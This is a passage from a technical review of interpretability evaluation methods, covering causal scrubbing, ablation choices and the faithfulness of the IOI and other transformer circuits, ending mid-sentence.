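The second explanation concerns induction heads in a two-layer language model with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. If a text contains A followed by B, and later ends with A, an induction head attends to the earlier B and raises the predicted probability that B comes next. For example, a model that splits "Dursley" into several tokens can complete the name after seeing it once.

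The researchers used web text ending in tokens after which this strategy often helps. They did not check whether it helped in each case, because they also wanted to explain how the model decides when to use it. The full model's loss was 0.160. When they replaced the outputs of the two induction heads with their outputs on a different text, the loss rose to 0.213. The percentages below are shares of this 0.053 increase.

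The naive account describes where an induction head's three inputs come from. Its query comes only from the current token. Its key comes only from an earlier head that copies information from the previous token. Its value comes only from the token it attends to. The researchers tested each claim separately and then all three together, and added missing paths step by step:

| Explanation | Query only | Key only | Value only | All together |
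|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds what first-layer heads typically pick up from the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Adds three heads that attend to repeats of the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Adds exceptions in the behaviour of the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

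With three tokens, an induction head can look for a longer match before copying. The three heads in the fourth row attend to every occurrence of the current token. They receive the same token embedding from each occurrence, so their output should be about the same as if they attended only to the current token. The researchers tested this simpler description. When they instead left these three heads and the previous-token head intact, they recovered 91%, but this version explains less about what the heads do.

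Redwood Research reports 86% in its summary of the method and 89% in its detailed account of the experiments. The extra 3 points come from the refinement in the last row. The previous-token head sometimes attends elsewhere, for instance after certain quotation marks or after "a" and "an". The researchers therefore sorted positions into typical and atypical and allowed swaps only within each group. They describe this rule as clearly somewhat wrong, but it improved the score.

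Most of these tests only ask which paths carry important information. They don't check what each node computes, as the parenthesis tests do.

The 35% also can't be compared directly with the parenthesis checker's 72%, because it is measured from a much stricter zero point. Running the induction heads on another text leaves the rest of the language model intact, whereas shuffling the parenthesis checker's outputs destroys all connection with the input. A score of 35% corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. If the zero point were instead a loss of 5, an invented value for a model whose predictions no longer relate to the text, the same naive explanation would score 99%.

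### The IOI circuit

At Redwood Research, Variengien ran two experiments on the IOI circuit. Each used pairs of sentences from the same template. Paths in the circuit received the original sentence, and all other paths received a sentence with random names for the subject and the indirect object. He measured the logit difference on 100 examples.

In the first experiment, he kept the circuit's heads and the connections between them, and separated each head's query, key and value. All MLPs along these paths also ran on the original sentence, because the IOI study made no claims about them. The average logit difference was 1.85, or 50% of the full model's.

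The second experiment counted only direct connections between heads in the circuit, so one head could no longer influence another through an MLP. Information could still take any route from the input to certain starting points, such as the queries of the S-inhibition heads. The logit difference fell to 0.83, or 22%.

Variengien gave two likely reasons why the first figure is so far below the original 87%. Resample ablation seems to do more damage than mean ablation in this case. Causal scrubbing also keeps only specific paths, while the original test kept whole heads, which left connections outside the proposed circuit intact.

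The results varied widely between sentences, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points in the first experiment and 64 in the second. With 100 examples, each average is uncertain by only about 6 points, so the drop from 50% to 22% is unlikely to be noise. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the scrubbed model would rank the wrong name above the correct one in about 19% of sentences in the first experiment and 37% in the second, compared with 0.7% for the full model in the original study.

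Variengien did not know how to interpret the percentages. He concluded that the explanation was not as good as he had thought, but the results were not low enough to cast serious doubt on the study's claims. He still considered the circuit one of the best small sets of paths for describing how the model performs the task, although many other paths matter too. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later called the results mediocre.

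Neither experiment tested the roles that Wang and colleagues assigned to the heads, because the circuit's paths always received the original sentence, not a different one with the same relevant features. A full test of the three-step algorithm would permit more swaps and probably score lower.

### How a false explanation can pass

In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) tested the method on small artificial graphs whose correct explanations they knew. One graph added four digits in a fixed order, and they tried explanations with all 24 possible orders. The method worked well on this graph. The correct order had no loss, and the loss for wrong orders increased with the number of intermediate sums they got wrong.

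Causal scrubbing also fails when two features always occur together in the dataset. Both features permit exactly the same swaps, so the method cannot tell which one the model uses. A similar problem arises when a single node in the explanation stands for a large part of the model. For example, if the explanation claims only that some part sorts a list, the test cannot show which sorting algorithm that part uses.

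Averages can also hide errors. In another graph, the input was a list of digits followed by either 1 or −1, and the task was to add them all. The model did this but always added 2 too many, so its error was 2 on every input. Scheurer and colleagues tested the false explanation that the last number does not matter:

| Original last number | Replacement | Share of cases | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or −1 | The same number | 50% | 2 |
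| 1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 25% | 4 |

The average error is still 2, so the false explanation recovers 100% of the loss, even though the swaps change half the outputs. Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the loss on individual inputs. They expect such cancellation to be more common when the model performs poorly, because swaps can then correct more mistakes.

Another option is to compare the scrubbed model's outputs directly with the full model's. The developers of causal scrubbing preferred average loss because they wanted to explain why a model performs well. Comparing outputs would also require explaining random variation that doesn't affect average performance. Whether this variation is worth explaining depends on the purpose. A mechanism that makes no difference on one dataset could matter on another.

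Omitting parts that work against the correct answer, such as the negative name mover heads in the IOI circuit, can also raise the score. Redwood Research explains that these parts may suppress a rule on inputs where it fails, so they only do harm on a dataset where the rule always works. Omitting them can hide the fact that an explanation has missed helpful components.

Drawing inputs independently can have a similar effect. In one parenthesis experiment, the researchers split head 2.1's input at each position into several terms and drew them from different strings. This more detailed explanation should normally have scored lower, but loss recovered rose from 77% to 84%. Mixing the terms had diluted the misleading signals that otherwise made the head's output indicate an unbalanced string. The researchers did not regard this as a real improvement.

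An explanation can even include correct answers that the model itself doesn't have. The researchers describe a game in which a model is asked for the last bit of a number's hash, a scrambled value that it cannot compute. In easy rounds, the model gains 2 points for a correct guess and loses 1 for a wrong one. In hard rounds, it gains 10 or loses 20. It can also answer "I don't know" for 0 points. Its best strategy is to guess in easy rounds and decline to guess in hard ones, which earns an average of 0.25 points per round if the two kinds are equally common.

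Suppose that, under a false explanation, the model gives the correct answer in hard rounds. In such a round, causal scrubbing can use the model's output from any input on which it supposedly gives that answer. Half the time, this input is an easy round in which the model output the right bit by chance. The scrubbed model therefore averages 5 points in hard rounds and 0.25 in easy ones, or about 2.6 overall, which is more than ten times the real model's score.

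The standard algorithm only swaps inputs with exactly the same value of a feature, so it is unsuitable for testing approximate claims about continuous quantities. It also cannot test a claim if no other input in the dataset has the required property.

### The proposed adversarial test

Redwood Research suggests adding an adversary who tries to change the score by making the explanation more detailed. If the explanation omits something important, the adversary can add it and the score will change. In the parenthesis experiment where mixing terms raised the score, the adversary could require all the terms at one position to come from the same string. The original explanation permits this, and it would lower the score from 84% back to 77%.

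The simplest form of the test combines the original explanation with the adversary's and permits only the swaps that both allow. A stronger version lets the adversary choose the most harmful of the permitted swaps. In the addition example, the adversary could always replace the last number with 1. Half the errors would then be 4 and half would be 2, for an average of 3. Scheurer and colleagues measured an error of 6 with random labels, so the false explanation would recover (6 − 3) / (6 − 2), or 75%, instead of 100%. One drawback is that a worst-case score is less informative about how wrong an explanation is overall.

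The researchers had not worked out a complete version of this test. The adversary may need to rewrite the model's graph in a way that is incompatible with the original explanation's graph, and the researchers did not know how to combine the two. They considered this a serious problem because their own explanations often relied on such rewriting.

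## The same circuit under other ablation methods

Wang and colleagues scored the IOI circuit at 87%, while Variengien's first causal scrubbing experiment gave 50%. Both tested the same heads, so the gap comes from how the researchers ran the tests. In 2024, Miller and colleagues studied this dependence by cataloguing the choices involved in ablating part of a transformer, then re-measuring three published circuits while changing some of those choices.

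### Six choices

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Divide the model into layers, attention heads, MLPs, single neurons or learned features |
| Component | Replace a node's output everywhere, the signal along one edge, or the signal along a whole path from input to output |
| Value | Insert zeros, a mean, an activation from another prompt, or an activation from an input with random noise added |
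| Token positions | Keep the circuit's parts running at every position, or only at the positions the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Replace clean activations in a run on the clean prompt, or restore clean activations in a run on the corrupted prompt |
| Set | Apply the replacement to the circuit, or to everything outside it |

The result that counts as success depends on both the direction of the intervention and the set of components it changes. In a clean run, ablating the circuit should destroy performance, and ablating everything else should preserve it. In a corrupted run, restoring the circuit's clean activations should recover performance, and restoring those of all other components should not.

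Researchers have measured faithfulness both by ablating everything outside the circuit and by restoring the circuit in a corrupted run, but the two tests can disagree completely. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an invented model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when it receives both words. Restoring only the neuron's clean activation in a run on random words makes the model output "Prize", because that activation already reflects the head's output. By this test, the neuron alone is a perfect circuit. But if everything except the neuron is ablated in a run on "Nobel Peace", the neuron never receives "Nobel" and the model no longer outputs "Prize".

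Miller and colleagues compared the protocols of seven earlier studies. One is the IOI study. Vig and colleagues (2020) examined gender bias, Meng and colleagues (2022) examined the recall of facts, and Conmy and colleagues (2023) built an automated search for circuits. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) studied the completion of Python docstrings, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied how a model picks a year later than a given one, and Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied the recall of athletes' sports. No two used the same combination of choices to evaluate their circuits:

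| Subject of the study | Granularity | Component | Value | Positions | Direction and set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Heads, neurons | Nodes | Resample | All | Restore the circuit |
| Recall of facts | Layers | Nodes | Resample | Specific | Restore the circuit |
| IOI | Heads | Nodes | Mean | Specific | Ablate the rest |
| Automated search | Heads, MLPs | Edges | Resample | All | Ablate the rest |
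| Docstrings | Heads | Nodes | Resample | All | Restore the circuit |
| Later years | Heads, MLPs | Paths | Resample | All | Ablate the rest |
| Athletes' sports | Heads, MLPs | Paths | Resample | Specific | Ablate the rest |

Even specialists can find it hard to tell what a study did. An appendix to the same paper describes the docstring test as ablating everything outside the circuit rather than restoring the circuit. Miller and colleagues also write in a post about the paper that the sports study used mean ablation, but their survey lists resampling.

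### The IOI circuit re-measured

Wang and colleagues ablated only nodes, which left extra connections active, such as those from the previous token heads directly to the name mover heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated every edge outside the circuit, the average score rose to close to 150%, according to their post. On a sentence where the full model's logit difference equals its average of 3.56, a score of 150% means a difference of 5.34, or odds of about 209 to 1 in favour of the right name instead of 35 to 1.

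The version of the test closest to what Wang and colleagues proposed keeps only the specified edges, at only the specified token positions. Miller and colleagues found that its median score was well over 100%, which they call concerning. A circuit at 150% is further from the full model than one at 87%. Edge ablation cuts everything that node ablation cuts, plus extra connections, so those connections must have lowered the logit difference on balance, and the node-ablation score included their effect.

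This result complicates Variengien's suggestion that keeping only specific paths lowered his score to 50%, because a restriction of the same kind raised the score here. Unlike his test, causal scrubbing gives every path through the model its own copy of the input, so his explanation may still hold for his own experiment.

The other changes had these effects:

- **Resample instead of mean ablation.** Using activations from single three-name sentences gave systematically lower scores than using their average. The difference was statistically significant for nodes (p = 0.00001) but not for edges.
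- **All positions instead of specified positions.** Ignoring the circuit's token positions consistently lowered the score.
- **More sentences in the average.** The score rose steadily as the researchers averaged over more three-name sentences.

The original study averaged over about seven sentences per template. Miller and colleagues could reproduce the 87% with about four, and they suspect the small sample came from an oversight in the code. The public version of the code divides the requested number of sentences among the templates, so a request for 100 sentences would leave six or seven for each of the 15 templates. The original study used a different codebase, but Miller and colleagues think the public version probably inherited this step from it.

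Resampling and small averaging sets may have given lower scores because a small average still favours particular wrong names, while a large one only removes the information. This is consistent with the statistics of averages. The random error of an average over n sentences is proportional to 1/√n, so with four sentences it is half the variation between single sentences, and with 100 it is a tenth. Mean ablation with one sentence is the same as resample ablation, so a small averaging set falls between the two methods. The 87% would therefore probably have been higher if Wang and colleagues had averaged over more sentences.

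### Averaging before or after dividing

Wang and colleagues averaged before dividing. When Miller and colleagues computed a percentage for each sentence and averaged those, the result was substantially higher. Two prompts are enough to show why:

| | Full model | Circuit | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 137.5% |

The ratio of the averages is 2.5/2.5, or 100%, but the average of the two percentages is 137.5%. The ratio of averages is itself a weighted average of the percentages, in which each prompt's weight is its share of the full model's total score. Prompt 1 contributes four fifths of that total and prompt 2 contributes one fifth:

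0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 200% = 100%

Averaging the percentages gives each prompt equal weight. If the full model scores 0.01 on a prompt and the circuit scores 2, the percentage for that prompt is 20,000%.

Miller and colleagues consider the average of percentages more natural and point out that the ratio of averages can also become extreme. Suppose the full model scores 1 on slightly more than half of the prompts and −1 on the rest, for an average of 0.01, while the circuit always scores 1. The ratio of averages is then 1/0.01, or 10,000%, although the average of the percentages is 1%.

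This kind of cancellation matters little in practice on IOI, because the full model prefers the right name in 99.3% of sentences. Near-zero scores are a greater concern, so the original order is the safer way to produce a single figure, though a single figure in either order doesn't show how much the sentences differ.

The circuit's faithfulness varies a great deal between sentences. Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of the sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few extreme scores reached tens of thousands of percent. Those outliers may mostly reflect tiny full-model scores, but they barely affect the middle half, so the circuit does depart from the full model on many sentences. Sentences that name the subject first scored systematically higher. The researchers conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not for many individual sentences, and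 they recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average. If half the sentences scored 40% and half 160%, the average would be 100% even though the circuit matched the model on none of them.

### Docstrings and athletes

The docstring circuit comes from a four-layer model without MLPs. Given a Python function and the start of its docstring, the model should predict the name of the next parameter. Heimersheim and Janiak measured how often the correct name had the highest logit. According to Miller and colleagues, this happened on 58% of prompts for the circuit and 56% for the full model, a ratio of 104%.

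Miller and colleagues repeated the test with other ablation methods. Edge ablation with resampling gave a lower score than the original node ablation, and edge ablation with means gave a much higher one. Keeping the circuit's parts only at their specified token positions reduced the score sharply, which they interpret as a sign that the circuit performs significant computation at other positions. On IOI, the same restriction had raised the score. The effect of changing the method therefore depends on the circuit, so no fixed correction can convert scores from one protocol to another.

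The sports circuit comes from Pythia 2.8B, an open language model. The task is to identify whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball, and the score is the share of prompts on which the model ranks the correct sport first. When Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the entire model, the score was about 33%, the same as random guessing. When they resampled the entire model, the score was 0%, because each corrupted prompt named an athlete from a different sport and so pushed the model towards a specific wrong answer.

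The circuit also scored 0% under resampling, far below its score under mean ablation. Normalising would not have raised the score, since the circuit did no better than the empty circuit. However, Nanda and colleagues wanted to find where the model recalls the fact, not to isolate everything it needs to give the answer. Ablating the circuit destroyed performance under both methods, which supports their claim about where recall happens.

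### Arguments over zero, mean and resample ablation

Wang and colleagues had objected to zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how models compensate for damage, adds that zero is typically outside a component's normal range unless training included randomly skipped layers. Niels and Iván give an example of the problem in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*. Node A performs a task by itself, while a second node always outputs +1 and a third always outputs −1, so those two cancel out. The circuit being tested consists of A and the −1 node. Zero ablation removes the +1, so the sum is off by 1 and the circuit fails. Resampling replaces the +1 with the same value from another prompt, so the circuit works perfectly.

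Zero ablation is still appropriate for some questions. One commenter on the post by Miller and colleagues argued that a researcher who wants to know everything required to produce a behaviour from scratch should remove constant signals too. But a high score under zero ablation may have other causes. In experiments on adapting models to less widely spoken languages, *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found that faithfulness varied more under zero ablation than under mean ablation. One Llama model kept much of its performance when the researchers zeroed all heads outside an alternative set, but removing that set did far less damage than removing the proposed circuit. The paper suggests that the alternative set's high score may reflect redundancy, or the removal of heads that had interfered with the answer.

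Mean ablation preserves constant signals but can still create values that the model never produces. Suppose a component outputs 2 on half the prompts and −2 on the other half, and a later component squares this output. The later component normally computes 4 on every prompt. It still computes 4 under resampling, but mean ablation replaces its input with 0, so it computes 0. In general, mean ablation measures the effect of the average activation, while repeated resampling measures the average effect of many activations. *The Hydra Effect* recommends averaging over several samples because a single resampled activation adds its own bias, as it did in the sports experiment.

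*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a study of models trained to have few connections, acknowledges Redwood Research's objections to mean ablation but defends it as a workable compromise. In early experiments, its researchers found explanations much harder to confirm when they resampled activations from the whole training distribution. Patching in activations from corrupted prompts was easier than mean ablation, but the resulting circuits were less complete and seemed unsatisfactory on inspection. A likely reason is that a corrupted prompt usually shares most of its words with the original, so the replacement activations retain much of the information that the circuit should supply.

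The choice of ablation value can also affect which components researchers identify. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked GPT-2 small's heads by how likely they were to be backups in the IOI task. Each ranking's score is the probability that it places a real backup head above a non-backup head, so 0.5 is chance. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampling, 0.699 with random values of matching mean and spread, and 0.753 with means. The paper's own method, which ablates heads in combination, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with all four. Some of the sensitivity to the ablation value may therefore come from ablating single heads in a model that can compensate for their loss.

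### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose replacing a component's activation with the value that does the least damage. They distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt performance. The first is deletion, the loss of the information in the original activation. The second is spoofing, where the new activation can mislead later components, either by making the input look like a different one or by contradicting what the rest of the model has computed. Only the damage from deletion shows how much the model needed the component.

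Optimal ablation replaces the component's activation with a constant a*, chosen to bring the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the full model's:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(X, a), M(X))

Here M(X) is the full model's prediction on input X, M(X, a) is its prediction when a replaces the activation, and L is the loss between the two. The researchers find a* numerically, starting from the mean.

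No ablation that ignores the current input can have a lower average loss than ablation with the best constant. Zero and mean ablation also use a constant, so they cannot do better. Resampling takes the value from a random prompt, so its expected loss is the average of the losses for the individual values. If three equally likely values gave losses of 2, 3 and 7, resampling would give 4 on average, while the best constant would give 2. All these methods remove the same information about the input, so Li and Janson attribute the extra loss entirely to spoofing.

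They ablated GPT-2 small's attention heads and MLPs one at a time on IOI and compared the resulting increases in loss. They also tested counterfactual ablation, which takes the activation from a copy of the same sentence with different names:

| Method | Loss under optimal ablation as a share of the loss under this method (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
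| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

By Li and Janson's reasoning, for the median component, spoofing accounts for about 89% of the damage from zero ablation, 82% from resampling, and 67% from mean ablation. The share is much smaller for counterfactual ablation because its replacement fits the rest of the sentence. But this method needs a suitable matching prompt for every prompt, and the replacement can reveal something about the original input.

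The differences persist for whole circuits. The researchers searched for the best 1,000-edge IOI circuit under each method and measured its loss as the KL divergence from the full model. The loss with optimal ablation was 32% lower than with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation, and 88% lower than with resampling.

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand also looked better under optimal ablation, where the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower. Under the other methods, the search found smaller circuits with losses 84–85% lower than the manual circuit's. Li and Janson take this as evidence for optimal ablation, since a careful manual study should have found the important components. But their argument assumes that the manual circuit is good, which is part of what a faithfulness test is meant to establish.

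The low losses under optimal ablation do not necessarily produce higher faithfulness percentages, because the best constants also lower the empty circuit's loss. Suppose that, under mean ablation, the empty circuit has a KL divergence of 3 and the tested circuit has 0.6. The normalised score is 1 − 0.6/3, or 80%. If optimal ablation reduces these values to 1 and 0.3, the score falls to 70%, even though the tested circuit's loss has halved.

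A further drawback of fitting the constants to the task is that the fitting procedure could supply information that helps the circuit. A constant cannot indicate which name to choose in a particular IOI sentence, but on other tasks it can supply a useful default. For example, when the model has to complete a year with one later than a given year, a constant that favours high digits would often help.

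Mueller and colleagues found no general advantage for optimal ablation in their benchmark. Circuits discovered with counterfactual ablation scored higher than those discovered with optimal or mean ablation, which scored about the same as each other. This was not a full test of optimal ablation, because they saved computation by fitting its constants separately from the circuit instead of optimising both together.

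### How the metric hides negative heads

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, studied how the choice of metric affects the search for important components. On IOI, they changed the second mention of the subject to the indirect object's name, which made the original subject's name the right answer. They restored the clean output of one attention head at a time and measured how far this brought back the original answer. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean across heads.

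With the logit difference or the KL divergence as the metric, the test detected both negative name mover heads. With the probability of the original answer, it missed one of them, and the reason is arithmetical. In the corrupted run, this probability averaged only 0.03. A probability cannot fall below zero, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. The average effect was 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.015, which put the threshold at

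0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027

A negative head would have had to remove almost all of the remaining probability to reach this threshold, but the missed head had an effect of −0.022. When the researchers replaced all the names in the sentence, the original answer's probability fell to 0.0005, and they could detect both negative heads with the logit difference but neither with the probability metric.

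The metric also changed the apparent location of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model from the same family. Zhang and Nanda compared the effects of restoring MLP outputs at the last token and at the middle tokens of the subject's name. When they corrupted the prompts by swapping in another subject, the last token's effect was 4.33 times as large as the middle tokens' by probability but only 1.22 times as large by logit difference. When they added random noise to the subject's embeddings, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had the larger effect only when measured by probability.

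Zhang and Nanda advise against random noise because it seems to disrupt the model's mechanisms. On clean IOI sentences, the name mover heads placed 58% of their attention on the indirect object. With noise, they placed 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' outputs recovered all of the logit difference after a name swap, but only 49% of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping similar words and using the logit difference as the metric, with KL divergence as a reasonable alternative metric.

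### A compiled model with a known circuit

A trained model's true circuit is unknown, so a disagreement between two tests does not show which one is right. Miller and colleagues therefore used two tiny transformers made with Tracr, a tool that converts a program directly into a transformer's weights. Because they know the program, they know what each connection does.

One of these models, X-Proportion, reports at each position what fraction of the characters so far are the letter x. For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. The program uses only the first layer's MLP and the second layer's attention head. One edge runs directly from the input to this head and carries both the character and its position, but the head uses only the position from this edge.

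The edge carries the same positional information in every prompt. Resampling it may change the character but not the position, so the model still gives the right answer and the edge does not belong to the circuit. Setting the edge to zero removes the position, so the model fails and the edge does belong. Mean ablation gives the same result as resampling if the average is computed separately for each position. An average over all positions, which *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses for its mean ablation, would remove the positional information, so the edge would again be necessary.

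The choice of ablation method affects how researchers judge automated searches for circuits. Conmy and colleagues defined the correct circuits for the Tracr models by zero ablation, but the three search algorithms they tested used resampling or an approximation of it. All three appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuits by resampling and adapted two of the algorithms to work with edges instead of nodes. All three then recovered the circuits perfectly. The third algorithm already worked with edges, so the new definition alone removed its apparent errors.

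### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts does not determine a best circuit until the researcher also specifies the ablation method and the metric. In X-Proportion, for instance, either answer about the edge can be right, depending on whether the circuit should compute the positions itself or may take them as given. They apply the same reasoning to IOI, where zero ablation would require the circuit to include whatever determines that a name should come next. Mean ablation over similar sentences supplies this information, so it tests only the choice of name.

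A commenter on their post pointed out that this difference depends on which text is averaged, since an average over ordinary web text would also remove the cue that a name comes next. The researchers agreed that their wording was imprecise. The task therefore depends on which prompts supply the replacement values and on whether those values are zeros, means or samples.

Differences in the task account for only part of the variation in the IOI scores. Mean and resample ablation over the same three-name sentences both remove the original names and keep the template, so they test the circuit on the same task, yet their scores differ. Li and Janson found even larger differences between replacements that all carry no information about the current input. Spoofing is a better explanation in these cases. The size of the averaging set does not change the task either, because averages over four sentences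 and over 100 both estimate the same value, and the larger set estimates it more accurately. The order of averaging only changes how researchers summarise the results.

Some of the choices also have a right answer. Miller and colleagues argue that if a study specifies a circuit by edges and token positions, the test should keep only those edges at those positions. By this standard, the original IOI test kept too many connections, so its 87% score does not describe the circuit in the published diagram.

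Papers still differ in which ablation method they use. Arora and colleagues use mean ablation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses resampling but notes that this gives an upper bound on what a circuit can do alone. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests fixed sets of heads under several kinds of replacement instead of assuming that one circuit is correct for all of them. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) tries both zero and mean ablation on each model and reports whichever yields the smaller circuit. This applies the same rule to every model, but the circuit sizes being compared may come from different ablation methods. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) observes that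 researchers often leave the replacement value, the metric and the reference prompts implicit.

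## The same circuit on other prompts

A faithfulness percentage depends on the choice of prompts, even when the ablation method and the metric stay the same. This is true even within the original IOI templates, which use the two names in either order. ABBA sentences mention the indirect object first ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"), and BABA sentences mention the subject first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"). Miller and colleagues found that the circuit scores higher on BABA sentences. The 87% is an average over both kinds, so a dataset with more BABA sentences would have produced a higher figure.

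The direction of this effect depends on the model. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) used an automated search to find IOI circuits in three models and tested them on each name order separately. In GPT-2 small, six of seven circuits scored higher on BABA. In Qwen2.5-7B, all seven scored higher on ABBA. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two scores never differed by more than 5 percentage points.

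A circuit's score on mixed prompts need not fall halfway between its scores on the two prompt orders. One of the GPT-2 circuits scored 40% on ABBA, 76% on BABA and 73% on a set that pooled both. When researchers average before dividing, each prompt is weighted by the gap between the full model and the empty circuit. BABA prompts therefore seem to dominate the pooled score, either because there are more of them or because their gaps are larger.

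### Duplicating the indirect object

According to the three-step algorithm, the model discards any name that occurs twice. Wang and colleagues used this to attack GPT-2 small by adding a sentence that repeats the indirect object. In one example, John and Mary go to the store, Mary has a good day, and John then gives a bottle of milk to someone the model must name. Both names now occur twice, so the algorithm has no name left to output. As a control, they used the same templates but repeated the subject instead.

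| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the subject | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the indirect object | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control shows that repeating the indirect object lowers performance, as the researchers had predicted, and that the extra sentence alone does not. But the model still ranked the right name above the wrong one in about 77% of cases, which the algorithm does not explain. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second mention of both names, which cannot happen in the original sentences. They also acknowledged that someone could have thought of this attack without knowing the circuit.

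The attack tested only the full model, but it also affects the circuit's faithfulness, because the full model's score is the denominator. If the circuit still had its original logit difference of 3.10 on these sentences, its plain ratio would be 3.10/1.23, or 252%.

### A circuit that outperforms the model

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the IOI circuit on sentences of this kind. Their DoubleIO prompts add "Mary was happy" before the final sentence, and their TripleIO prompts also add "Mary sat on a bench". They generated 200 prompts of each type and mean-ablated everything outside the circuit, as in the original study.

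| Prompts | Full model | Circuit | Plain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 90% |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 129% |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 259% |

The circuit's logit difference stays close to 3 on all three prompt sets, while the full model's falls by almost two thirds. If the circuit had scored 3.119 on every set, the ratios would still have been 147% on DoubleIO and 254% on TripleIO. Most of the increase in the ratio therefore comes from the full model getting worse at the task.

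Nainani and colleagues attribute the circuit's advantage to the ablation. In the full model, the heads that detect repeated names respond to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". One of the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name mover heads away from the subject, then divides its attention between the two. But the circuit includes the detecting heads only at the second mention of the subject, because the sentences used to find it repeated no other name. Ablating everything else removes the signal that "Mary" was repeated and leaves only the one about "John", so the circuit suppresses "John" and outputs "Mary".

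The researchers call this S2 hacking, after S2, the label for the subject's second mention. The ablation effectively gives the circuit the name to reject. The circuit gains no such advantage on the original prompts, where the subject is the only repeated name, so the 87% could not have revealed the problem.

Nainani and colleagues also searched for new circuits on the DoubleIO and TripleIO prompts. These circuits contained every head of the original and added only connections from the extra words. Their edge overlap with the original was 92% for DoubleIO and 85% for TripleIO. The researchers conclude that the original circuit generalises surprisingly well, but also call its performance on these prompts unfaithful to the model. Both can be true because the model seems to reuse the same heads, while the original circuit lacks the connections that make the task harder for the model.

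### Circuits found on different versions of a task

Nainani and colleagues tested one hand-found circuit on new prompts. Rai and colleagues instead searched for a separate circuit on each version of a task and then tested it on the other versions. They studied IOI, addition, the completion of repeated sequences, and entity binding, in which the model has to recall which object is in which box. Across the four tasks, they wrote 32 variants, with 600 prompts each for finding a circuit and 200 for testing it. The IOI variants include:

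- **Passive:** "John was given a drink by" replaces "John gave a drink to".
- **Three people:** two of them give something to the third.
- **Filler:** an added sentence mentions the indirect object again, as in the duplicated-name attack.
- **Letters:** "Person X" and "Person Y" replace the names.

For each variant, the search scored every edge by its estimated effect on the output and averaged the scores over the prompts. It kept the top 5% of edges, about 1,600 in GPT-2 small. The researchers then ablated all other edges by resampling from a corrupted prompt and computed the normalised ratio of logit differences. For most IOI variants, the corrupted prompt replaces the subject's second mention with a random name.

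They compared three ways of estimating an edge's effect. E-Act ablates each edge in turn. Edge attribution patching (EAP) approximates the result from gradients, which is faster but less accurate, and EAP-IG is a refined version of EAP. The choice matters a great deal for GPT-2 small on the two name orders:

| Search method | ABBA circuit on ABBA | ABBA circuit on BABA | BABA circuit on ABBA | BABA circuit on BABA |
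|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | −12% | 20% | −25% | 12% |
| EAP-IG | 59% | 52% | 55% | 85% |
| E-Act | 87% | 54% | 93% | 94% |

In the first row, the ABBA circuit scores −12% on ABBA prompts, the kind used to find it, which is worse than the empty circuit. It scores 20% on BABA prompts, but the BABA circuit also scores higher on those, so this doesn't show that the ABBA circuit specialises in them. Rai and colleagues warn that EAP circuits this weak do not explain even the data used to find them, so differences between them are not evidence about the model's mechanisms.

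The other two methods find much better circuits, and both show a different pattern. The BABA circuit does about as well as the ABBA circuit on ABBA prompts, but the ABBA circuit scores 33 to 40 points lower than the BABA circuit on BABA prompts.

Comparing two circuits on the same prompts, as here, is safer than comparing one circuit's scores on two sets, because some prompts give low scores to almost any circuit. Rai and colleagues define the shortfall of circuit i on variant j as

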